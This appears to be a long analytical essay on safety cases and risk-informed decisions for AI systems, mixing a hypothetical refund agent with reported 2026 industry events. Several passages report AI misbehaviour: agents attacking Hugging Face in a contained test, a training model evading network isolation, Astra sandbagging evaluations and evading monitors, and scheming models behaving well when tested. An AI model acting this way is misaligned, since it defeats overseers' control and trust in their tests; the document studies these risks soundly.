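The official inquiry, Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a very hot duct. The danger had existed for decades, and the safety case was the best opportunity to find it. But the people who prepared it assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the work as a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified".

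Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, explains in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) why such failures are likely. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't, a tendency known as confirmation bias. A hazard analyst instead has to find ways the system could be unsafe. Confirmation bias could easily have affected the refund firm's analysts, because the 2 percent figure for reconciliation was available, looked relevant and supported a launch.

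Defenders reply that the Nimrod accident discredits one careless safety case, not the method. Haddon-Cave's findings support them, since he believed a competent case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the accident. Assurance 2.0 also answers Leveson by requiring authors to look for defeaters. But an author who wants the system launched can write weak defeaters and refute them all. The requirement works much better if someone else writes the defeaters, preferably someone who gains nothing from the launch.

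Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong. Some AI researchers now propose that reviewers read a risk case alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that authorities including the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. That history is a weak reason against the proposal, because a document by someone trying to show that a system is dangerous is a sensible way to guard against confirmation bias, whatever it is called.

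### Putting a number on confidence

Several researchers have proposed formulas that combine confidence in the parts of a safety case into a single figure for the whole. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed these formulas in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017). The proponents had rarely tested their formulas by controlled experiment or against historical cases. They usually presented one example in which the formula gave a plausible answer, and Graydon and Holloway constructed other examples in which the formulas gave implausible answers.

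A deliberately crude formula, averaging the confidence in each subclaim, shows how this can happen. Suppose the refund firm is 99.9 percent confident about the limit on single refunds, 95 percent about ordinary errors and only 30 percent about fraud. The average is 75 percent, which seems fairly high, although the top claim fails if the fraud subclaim does. If the firm adds the irrelevant subclaim that the agent is polite, and is 99 percent confident in it, the average rises to 81 percent.

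Bloomfield and Rushby's method avoids this error by requiring people to check the logic before they calculate anything. Each deductive step includes only relevant subclaims, and strong support for some of them can't make up for a lack of support for a necessary one. However, the inputs to the calculation are still judgements. Graydon and Holloway concluded that such techniques need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. The directors would learn more from a list of the unanswered defeaters than from a percentage.

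### Safety cases for general-purpose models

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Marie Buhl and colleagues, helped bring the method to the most advanced AI systems. It argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, where "safe enough" means posing no unacceptable risk. The proposal covers the companies that develop these models but not those that build products on them, such as the refund firm.

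This division of labour is awkward, because the hazards arise where people use the system. American regulators certify aircraft, engines and propellers, but they certify flight software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. As Bloomfield and Rushby point out, the developer of a general-purpose model does not know where customers will use it, so the makers of each application have to do much of the safety work. The refund firm knows its customers and its payment system but has little insight into the model, while the developer knows more about the model but little about the firm's customers or payment system.

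*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes two boundaries that a safety engineer normally draws at the start. One separates the system from its environment. If it is too narrow, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if it is too wide, the designer is responsible for things he cannot control. The other is the operational design domain, the conditions that the safety claim covers. Engineers also usually limit the case to intended use and leave out adversaries.

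For the refund agent, the boundaries are clear. The guard and the returns staff are inside the system, and the customers are outside. But the safety case can't leave out adversaries, since fraud is the main risk. Long argues that applying these methods to highly capable AI soon runs into unsolved scientific problems, the same ones studied in agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they behave. It is hard to specify the operating conditions of a system that may create new ones. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test that was supposed to be contained, so any safety case that treated the test environment as the system's boundary would have been wrong about where the system could act.

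### The argument that a model is unable to do harm

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by arguing that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm in any setting. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by Arthur Goemans and colleagues, applies this "inability argument" to hacking. It came out of the safety case work of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The argument has four stages:

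1. List the risk models, the ways in which somebody could use the AI system to cause unacceptable harm through cyber attacks.
2. For each one, choose proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that need the same skills.
3. Fix the conditions of the test, such as the tools the model may use.
4. Run the tests and connect the results to the claim that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

Suppose the risk model is an amateur who uses AI to break into a hospital's network, and the proxy task is to break into a small practice network. In outline, the argument is then:

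- If the model could carry out the attack, it could do the proxy task.
- The model cannot do the proxy task.
- Therefore the model could not carry out the attack.

The deduction is valid, so the dispute is about the premises. The first premise requires the proxy task to be no harder than the attack in any relevant respect. It would be false if the practice network had unusually good defences. The second premise sets an upper bound on the model's ability, which Barnett and Thiergart say evaluations cannot establish.

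Feakins and colleagues found a gap at this point in the template. The claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument to explain why the evidence supports it. In Assurance 2.0's terms, the step from something measured to something useful lacks a side-claim. No set of failed attempts could justify a claim of "no risk" either. The missing premise is easy to add, but evidence for it is hard to find.

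The argument also stops working once a model can do the proxy tasks. The developer then has to show that safeguards will prevent harm or that the model will not attempt it. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He concludes that safety cases for such models will rest on unprincipled judgements, and that auditors, under strong pressure to let work continue, will end up giving "a stamp of approval" to dangerous work. He adds that complicated cases without a clear standard leave room for favouritism between companies.

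Westover's prediction about auditors is speculative, but the gap he describes is real. An inability argument needs only the model's best performance on a set of tasks, whereas a safety case for a capable model has to cover what the model will choose to do, including in situations that no tester has created. A poor safety case does harm if people treat its approval as settling whether the model is safe, but it isn't necessarily worse than none, because an argument with a visible weak premise is easier to reject than a bare assurance from the developer.

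### The charge of justifying release after the fact

Feakins and colleagues' main criticism is that in much of the work on advanced AI, developers wait until a model is finished to assess whether it is safe to release. The model then counts as safe because testers failed to find a problem. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until they retire the system, so hazards found early change the design.

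Feakins and colleagues compare AI systems with aircraft engines. An engine is safe to use because of particular decisions engineers made throughout its design, and firing birds into it is one check among many. Long before anyone tests whether a model refuses a request, an AI developer could similarly change its training data to reduce the risk that it helps make weapons. They argue that developers who borrow only the name and the final document lose their reason for using safety cases, which was the method's record in other industries.

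The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt is more critical. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning effects on what people come to believe, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risks, from the first day of development. This is a fair account of good practice, but a company that has to argue that its system is safe still has a motive to collect the evidence that helps its argument, as Leveson warned, and starting earlier does not remove that motive.

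Their own model case shows that much remains difficult even with a better process. Its top goal is that an advanced AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". The case addresses two dangers under this goal: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each, it lists measures during development, at release and afterwards.

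Their example of reducing a risk is work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, which cut a model's rate of scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. The developer might then accept the remainder as residual risk. But these percentages measure how often the model behaved badly in tests. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe from them requires the same side-claims that the inability argument lacked, and a scheming model has a reason to behave well when it recognises a test.

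Feakins and colleagues also acknowledge that the usual method of multiplying probability by severity fails if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, because the severity would be effectively infinite. They turn instead to the British rule that a risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, which lets the "risk owner" stop adding safeguards when the cost is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This is reasonable for the refund agent, since the firm would bear most of the losses, but a developer of advanced AI would be accepting a risk on behalf of people who have no say in it.

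### OpenAI's guidelines

Some developers have begun to use safety cases for training as well as release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, states that any reinforcement learning run on the company's most advanced models should require "structured safety documentation" before it continues. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The guidelines partly address the complaint about timing, although The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they cover neither internal nor external deployment.

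The guidelines ask developers to do the following, among other things:

- Review training data for tasks that reward cheating.
- Track how often models recognise that they are in a test, and set thresholds that block further training.
- Keep automated graders from seeing a model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach it to hide its intentions there.
- Attack their own containment with models from the training run, and close the gaps they find.
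- Store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
- Monitor agents live, with a system that can pause a run automatically.

Several items in the guidelines correspond to parts of a safety case. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the guidelines provide for recorded dissents and a statement of residual risks, and require approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. A dissent corresponds to a defeater in a safety case. He considers the list a great improvement on present practice, but doubts that the whole list would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about its reliance on enumeration, and would count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it.

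The worry about enumeration is justified. A list of safeguards becomes a safety case only when somebody argues that the safeguards are sufficient, and that argument needs a side-claim covering the dangers nobody listed. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new levels of capability bring unforeseen complexity.

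In November 2026, OpenAI described its practice in firmer terms. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and from there to the public. The paper is less firm about who examines the result. It says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI could skip these checks without breaking its word.

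OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, so that one can stop what another misses. This argument is strong only if the layers fail independently. Monitoring works best when a model's written reasoning reveals what it intends. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three former members of OpenAI's safety staff, warn that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to intent. This decline would weaken both live monitoring and any investigation that relied on the stored records. In a safety case, their warning would be a defeater for every branch that depends on readable reasoning.

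They wrote the letter after OpenAI dismissed them in autumn 2026. Wang had helped lead its safety case programme. They fear that the dismissals will discourage others from raising concerns. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said that the researchers had broken rules on handling sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. But a method that depends on insiders to write down their doubts works badly if they believe, rightly or wrongly, that they could be fired for it.

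### What a rating of "low" commits a company to

Anthropic publishes system cards and risk reports that summarise its argument about misalignment, the risk that a model will act against its developers' intentions. It rated this risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

The change is informative, because a company has little reason to give its newer product a worse rating unless it believes that rating. But verbal ratings, like the levels in a risk matrix, do not specify how much worse the risk is. One reader may take "low" to mean a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe in a year, and another may take it to mean 1 in 100,000. A year without a catastrophe would be unsurprising either way, so it could hardly prove the rating wrong.

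A rating has a definite meaning if the company defines it as a range of probabilities for a given size of harm over a given period. It restricts the company only if a rule set in advance ties it to an action, such as holding back any model rated "moderate". The refund firm's limit of 1 in 1,000 meets both conditions. If the estimate rises to 1 in 400, the directors have to change the system, cancel the launch or admit that they are raising the limit.

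### Who checks the argument

A claim of low risk is more credible if people outside the company have examined the evidence. In 2025 METR, the evaluator that tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed an Anthropic risk report on an earlier model and agreed that the risk was very low, but its agreement does not extend to later models. Anthropic has since promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise in September 2026.

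On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Each assessor receives the access that OpenAI considers necessary for its task, which may include unreleased models, training data and conversations with staff.

Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to examine four claims:

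- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert OpenAI's safeguards.
- Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce any.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

This is a small safety case in which the claim about detection is a side-claim for the two before it. If OpenAI could not detect such reasoning, the absence of subversion in tests and internal use would be much weaker evidence, so a reader of Apollo's reports should look at the detection claim first.

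Apollo will publish two reports, which are to include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions. It may use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. These terms protect Apollo's right to reach a negative conclusion, but the public may not see the evidence for a conclusion and would then have to trust Apollo instead of OpenAI.

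British law requires operators of offshore installations to have a safety case. AISI did much to develop safety cases for AI, but its work places no comparable duty on developers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers, and offers to help them establish good practice that could later inform formal standards.

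## How should a decision-maker weigh a risk assessment?

A decision-maker should weigh a risk assessment alongside other protections against error, and check whether a plausible mistake in it would change the decision. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, came to a similar view after more than 20 years of working with numerical estimates of risk. In a 1999 policy paper, it called a decision "risk-based" if it rests on the estimates alone, and "risk-informed" if it also rests on other factors. The NRC declined to make risk-based decisions about reactors because the estimates were too uncertain and might be incomplete.

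Its guidance on changes to a power plant shows what the other factors are. Suppose an operator wants to test a backup pump every three months instead of every month. The operator has to estimate how much this would raise the frequency of core damage. An increase below one in a million per reactor-year counts as very small, but even then the change must comply with the regulations, leave several layers of protection in place and preserve the safety margins, and the operator must monitor its effects.

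These conditions guard against errors that the estimate cannot reveal. A safety margin, such as building a pipe to withstand twice the expected pressure, helps if someone miscalculated the pressure. A second layer of protection helps if the first fails in a way nobody listed. Anyone who relied only on the estimate would remove any layer that barely lowered the estimated risk, even though the risk model might be wrong about that layer.

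In a risk-informed decision, "other factors" can become an excuse for ignoring an unwelcome risk estimate. The NRC limits this danger by writing its conditions down in advance and requiring a change to meet all of them. A change must therefore have both an acceptable risk estimate and sound layers of protection.

### How much evidence is enough

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that how strong the evidence for a hypothesis must be before we accept it depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Evidence never establishes a scientific hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. We would want far more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

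A simple formula expresses the idea. If acting on a hypothesis H brings a benefit B when H is true and a loss C when it is false, and doing nothing brings neither, then acting is worthwhile on average if

P(H) > C / (B + C)

If the refund firm's risk model is right, the launch is worth 39,000 dollars a year on average, a gain of 40,000 minus an expected fraud loss of 1,000. If the model is wrong and the yearly risk of ruin is 1 in 50, the launch loses 160,000 dollars a year on average. The firm therefore needs to be at least 80 percent confident in the model, and its 95 percent confidence is enough. If the launch would lose 2 million dollars a year when the model is wrong, the firm would need to be 98 percent confident, and 95 percent would not be enough.

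Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that accepting hypotheses is not the scientist's job. One finding may be used in many decisions, and an error would have different consequences in each, so no single standard of evidence can suit them all. A scientist should report how probable the hypothesis is and leave the choice to whoever has to act. Rudner had anticipated this answer, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 95 percent has accepted another hypothesis, namely that 95 percent is the right figure. Jeffrey denied that assigning a probability amounts to accepting anything.

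Jeffrey's advice is the better guide to writing a risk report. If the analysts tell the directors only that fraud is "not a significant risk", they have made the directors' decision for them without showing how. But Rudner is right that values enter earlier, as the analysts decide when to stop looking for hazards, which scenarios to leave out and whether to spend a week checking a doubtful assumption. These choices depend on how much the analysts think a mistake would matter, so the directors should tell them before they begin how serious a mistake would be.

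### The refund decision

On average, the launch pays for itself if the yearly probability of ruinous fraud is below

40,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.4 percent

The estimates already made for the firm fall on both sides of this line.

| Assumption | Yearly probability of ruin | Expected fraud loss | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk model is right | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 dollars | 39,000 dollars |
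| There is a 5 percent chance that it is wrong | 11 in 10,000 | 11,000 dollars | 29,000 dollars |
| Forged documents fool the staff half the time | 25 in 10,000 | 25,000 dollars | 15,000 dollars |
| There is a 20 percent chance that the model is wrong | 41 in 10,000 | 41,000 dollars | −1,000 dollars |

The directors only need to know whether the probability is above or below 0.4 percent. The original estimate could be too low by a factor of almost 40 without changing the decision, so the case for launching is more robust than the quality of the estimate suggests.

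The case for launching is less robust to doubts about the model as a whole. The second and fourth rows assume that the yearly risk is 1 in 50 if the model is wrong. In that case, launching is no longer worthwhile once the chance that the model is wrong exceeds about 20 percent. If the risk would instead be 1 in 10, a 4 percent chance is enough to rule out the launch, and the firm's own estimate is 5 percent. The decision depends more on these two guesses, the chance that the model is wrong and the risk if it is, than on the three inputs the analysts spent their time estimating.

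### When expected value is the wrong rule

Expected value is a good rule for a gambler who can play many times and survive every loss, but a firm that goes bankrupt cannot win its money back the next year. If a firm launches ten products, each with a just under 0.4 percent chance of ruining it in a given year, every launch passes the test separately, but together they give the firm a nearly 4 percent chance of ruin each year.

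Economists often allow for this by assuming that each halving of someone's wealth is equally bad. A loss then matters more the closer it comes to taking everything. Under this assumption, a firm worth $12 million should launch only if the chance of losing $10 million is below 0.19 percent, about half the break-even figure. For a firm worth $10.1 million, the limit falls to 0.09 percent, so it should launch if the chance is 1 in 10,000 but not if it is 11 in 10,000.

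A precautionary limit is a simpler alternative. The directors said they would tolerate a yearly chance of ruin of at most 1 in 1,000, whatever the gain. The original estimate is well within that limit. An estimate of 11 in 10,000 is just over it, so the limit rules out the launch even though it would still be profitable on average. A limit protects people who would bear the loss without sharing the gain, such as employees who would lose their jobs. But it treats an estimate slightly above it very differently from one slightly below, even when nobody can tell the two apart.

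British safety law combines a limit with a duty to keep reducing risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains that, for nuclear plants, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, the risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a safeguard can be omitted only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Critics say this rule is vague and can stifle innovation.

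The refund firm shows where the vagueness comes from. Suppose it can add two safeguards for 15,000 dollars a year. The guard would enforce the daily limit of 10,000 dollars, and outsiders would count the returned goods every month, so that forged documents could not hide a fraud for more than 30 days. If the risk is 1 in 10,000, these safeguards prevent at most 1,000 dollars of expected loss a year and cost 15 times what they save. If the risk is 11 in 10,000, they cost less than 1.5 times what they save. Whether the cost is grossly disproportionate therefore depends on the risk estimate, which the directors were already unsure about.

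Under deep uncertainty, when people cannot agree on a model or on how probable each model is, they can look for an option that does tolerably well under all the models they take seriously. The table shows the firm's average yearly result in dollars under three of these models. The figures for the launch with safeguards are based on the cautious assumption that fraudsters who deceive the agent always get past the daily reconciliation and steal $300,000 before the monthly count exposes them.

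| Option | Original model | Forgeries also fool the staff | The agent is also easy to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch as designed | 39,000 | 15,000 | −160,000 |
| Launch with safeguards | 23,500 | 23,500 | 13,000 |
| Do not launch | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At worst, the launch with safeguards earns $15,500 less than the best option under the same model, while the launch as designed can earn $173,000 less. This method doesn't require probabilities for the models, but its result depends on which models people include. A sufficiently pessimistic model can make every option except inaction look bad, so someone has to justify including each model.

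At the firm's estimate of a 5 percent chance that the model is wrong, the safeguards lower the expected gain by about 6,000 dollars a year, which the directors can regard as an insurance premium. If they put that chance above about 8 percent, the safeguards raise the expected gain. Since nobody has reviewed the model independently, the directors have good reason to pay for the safeguards.

### When another test is worth its cost

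A test is worth paying for only if some result would change the decision. Suppose a perfect test could tell the firm whether its model is wrong. With 95 percent probability it would confirm the model, and the firm would launch as it had intended. With 5 percent probability it would expose the error, and the firm would add the safeguards and earn 13,000 dollars a year instead of losing 160,000. The test is therefore worth

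0.05 × 173,000 = 8,650 dollars

for the first year, and more if the agent will run for longer. Real tests are imperfect. If submitting forged documents to the agent and the staff would expose a wrong model 60 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm, the exercise is worth about 5,200 dollars. The firm should do it if it costs 3,000. Another 3,000 conversations with ordinary customers might cost the same but would reveal almost nothing about organised fraud.

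Waiting for more evidence also has a cost, which a reversible first step can reduce. If the forgery exercise took three months and the firm postponed the launch until it was over, the firm would lose more than 7,000 dollars in expected gains. If it instead launched with the safeguards, planning to remove them if the test went well, it would give up only about 500 dollars a month.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend assessing the criticality of the decision as well as that of the system. This includes how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether it would be possible to recover. A firm that deploys a refund agent can switch it off within minutes, but a developer that publishes a model's parameters cannot take them back. The same estimate of risk should therefore justify deploying the agent more readily than publishing the parameters.

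### How people use scores that come with warnings

Courts have tried to make risk scores safe to use by attaching warnings to them. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed the six-year prison sentence a judge had given Eric Loomis after seeing a report that rated him a high risk. The rating came from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely offenders are to commit further crimes. The court allowed judges to consider such scores but not to use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

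It also required written warnings to judges that the company keeps its method secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, that nobody had validated the program on Wisconsin's population, that studies suggest it may rate minority offenders too high, and that it was built for decisions made after sentencing. These warnings are useful, but they don't include guidance on how far to discount a high score, so one judge might ignore the score and another might read the warnings and follow it anyway.

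Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examined a Kentucky law that required judges to consider a risk score in bail decisions from 2011. If judges had followed the recommendations attached to the scores, they would have released roughly 90 percent of defendants without requiring money at the first decision, but they did so for fewer than a third. The law changed how judges set bail, but it increased releases only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crimes by released defendants rose slightly. A forecast based on the score's accuracy would not have predicted these results, because they depended on how judges used the score.

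The computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen studied the same problem experimentally in *Disparate Interactions* (2019). They asked online volunteers to predict whether defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested before trial. Volunteers who saw an algorithm's prediction still did worse than the algorithm alone. They also could not judge how accurate the algorithm's predictions or their own had been, which a person must be able to do to give a score the right weight.

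Green and Chen (2021) later tested, with 2,140 people, whether a risk score changes what people value as well as what they expect. Some participants decided whether to detain defendants, and others decided whether to grant government loans for home improvements. Seeing a score made the first group react more strongly to differences in risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 percent. It made the second group more cautious and reduced the aid they granted by 8.3 percent. Even a correct risk score can lead decision-makers to give less weight to considerations that have no score.

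These findings apply only partly to decisions about AI systems. Green and Chen's participants were lay people making simulated decisions. Judges see many similar cases, while a company releases a few models a year, each different from the last. A judge may also face public anger for releasing someone who then commits a crime, which encourages caution, whereas a company usually gains from releasing a model. Still, the evidence gives little reason to think a caveat is enough. SaferAI advised readers not to base decisions on its exact figures, but experience with court scores suggests that some readers will do so and others will ignore the analysis entirely.

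### Thresholds that inform a decision

A decision-maker can give a risk estimate a definite role by deciding in advance what action it will trigger. Koessler and colleagues define a risk threshold as a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should happen at most once in a billion flight-hours. A capability threshold is instead a level of ability, such as being able to give useful instructions for making a biological weapon, at which a developer has to add safeguards.

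Risk thresholds address the harm itself. A company that relies only on capability thresholds may accept much more risk from hacking than from biology without noticing, because it has no common unit for comparing them. Setting a risk threshold in advance also makes it harder to see an estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable.

Nobody can yet estimate risks from advanced AI reliably, so Koessler and colleagues propose that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to do. They want risk thresholds to inform, but not determine, both where companies set capability thresholds and what companies decide to do. Crossing a risk threshold might, for instance, oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests.

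The refund firm could apply this method to its limit of 1 in 1,000. It expects an organised attack once in ten years, and it fears that skilled forgers would get past the staff half the time. If the agent accepts a fraction d of their claims, the yearly chance of ruin is

0.1 × d × 0.5

This stays within the limit only if d is at most 2 percent. The directors can now require that the agent accept no more than 2 in 100 well-made forgeries, a capability threshold that testers can check. If the agent rejected all 150 forgeries in a test, the rule of three would support that claim at 95 percent confidence, provided that real fraudsters' forgeries are no better than the testers'. The limit on risk justifies this threshold, and nobody has to observe a ruinous fraud to test it.

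A company that cannot move a risk threshold has a stronger motive to lower its risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies give each step of a risk model to a different assessor so that nobody can easily manipulate the overall estimate. But dividing the work makes it easier to overlook dependence between the steps, as when the same forgery fools both the agent and the staff.

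Other industries don't offer an obvious level of acceptable risk to copy either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the accepted yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Few regulators seem to have set their figures by systematically weighing costs and benefits, and most appear to have borrowed them from one another. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set such limits for AI. Until regulators do so, each company sets its own limit whenever it releases a model.

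The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, takes a similar approach. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to estimate the probability and severity of "systemic" risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons or developers losing control of a model. They may express the result as a number, a range or a description. They define tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and leave a safety margin for errors in the assessment. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take further measures, which can include withholding or withdrawing the model.

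The Code thus requires companies to connect their assessments to a decision, and the required margin is a risk-informed element in the NRC's sense. But the Code sets no common level of acceptable risk, so two companies could both follow it and reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models. A reader would have to compare the companies' criteria to find out why.

### OpenAI's decisions about Astra

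In August 2026, OpenAI had to act before it knew whether a model had crossed one of the company's safety thresholds. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model has "Critical" cyber capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after early tests, the company "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level.

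That wording sets a low standard of evidence for caution, which is reasonable. Unnecessary caution wastes time and computing power, but that is much less harmful than treating a dangerous model as ordinary, which could lead to attacks on other people's systems like those by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face the month before. OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, began monitoring all of its work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the stricter security rules.

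The measures delayed training and raised computing costs. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, partly in response to the Hugging Face attack, and was still holding back its largest planned training run. Monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered. Staff were to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false.

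By 1 September, OpenAI had stronger evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored perfectly on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so the company built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI then declared that Astra met the Critical threshold. The caution in August would have been justified even if Astra had fallen short of the threshold, because a decision has to be judged by what people could know at the time.

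In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning, but limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Uncertainty had been enough for OpenAI to restrict the model in August, but to release it, OpenAI needed positive evidence that the safeguards worked. Most of the evidence it published came from its own tests.

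In tests with disguised or manipulative requests for help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59 percent chance of getting at least one past the model's refusals. OpenAI has further layers of protection, including programs that scan for misuse, and the safety of the release depends on how well they catch what the model lets through.

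OpenAI also gave Astra very hard or impossible hacking tasks with tempting opportunities to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reports that Astra could underperform on evaluations without being caught when researchers told it to, and that it could sometimes evade the monitors during sabotage tasks. Its written reasoning was also less likely than its predecessor's to reveal misconduct. OpenAI pointed out that these findings came mainly from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide. They show what Astra can do rather than what it is inclined to do, but someone who relies on a good test result needs to know that the model can deliberately perform badly on a test.

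OpenAI's Sam Altman said it was not a good strategy to keep powerful models "to a chosen few", according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* quotes Nick Mo, the head of a security firm, who argued that criminals already have freely available models with similar abilities, so restrictions mainly hamper legitimate customers. If he is right about those models, Astra's release would add little risk. But Koessler and colleagues warn that if every company reasons this way, measuring its own risk against what competitors have released or are about to release, each can call its contribution small while the total keeps rising.

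John Strand, who owns another security firm, objected that AI companies had spent more than a year warning that safeguards were needed without adding them, and said that nobody should trust the companies to police themselves. The events of August weaken his view because OpenAI did slow down at considerable cost, but they also support it because OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided when to resume.

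The new controls did not prevent another failure. On 20 September, a model in training got around OpenAI's network isolation through a faulty setting and gained limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese technology news report. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a "control room" that can stop research models' output within 35 seconds of an order. In November it launched *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a specialised model for finding and repairing security flaws, while still holding back the general model GPT-6.1 Astra, which needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

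### Working with an imperfect assessment

Before reading an estimate, the directors of the refund firm should ask what value would change their choice. They would find that the launch is not worthwhile on average if the estimate is above 0.4 percent, and that the safeguards pay for themselves if the model has more than about an 8 percent chance of being wrong. Knowing these figures in advance makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient result and helps the analysts see where more work would be useful.

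Comparisons between options are usually more reliable than absolute values, because some errors affect both sides equally. The firm expects one organised attack every ten years. If attacks come every year instead, the expected fraud loss is ten times as high both with and without the safeguards, so the ratio between the two is unchanged. The ratio can still mislead if an error, such as careless counting of returned goods, affects only one side. A decision-maker also needs an absolute estimate to tell whether the safer option is safe enough.

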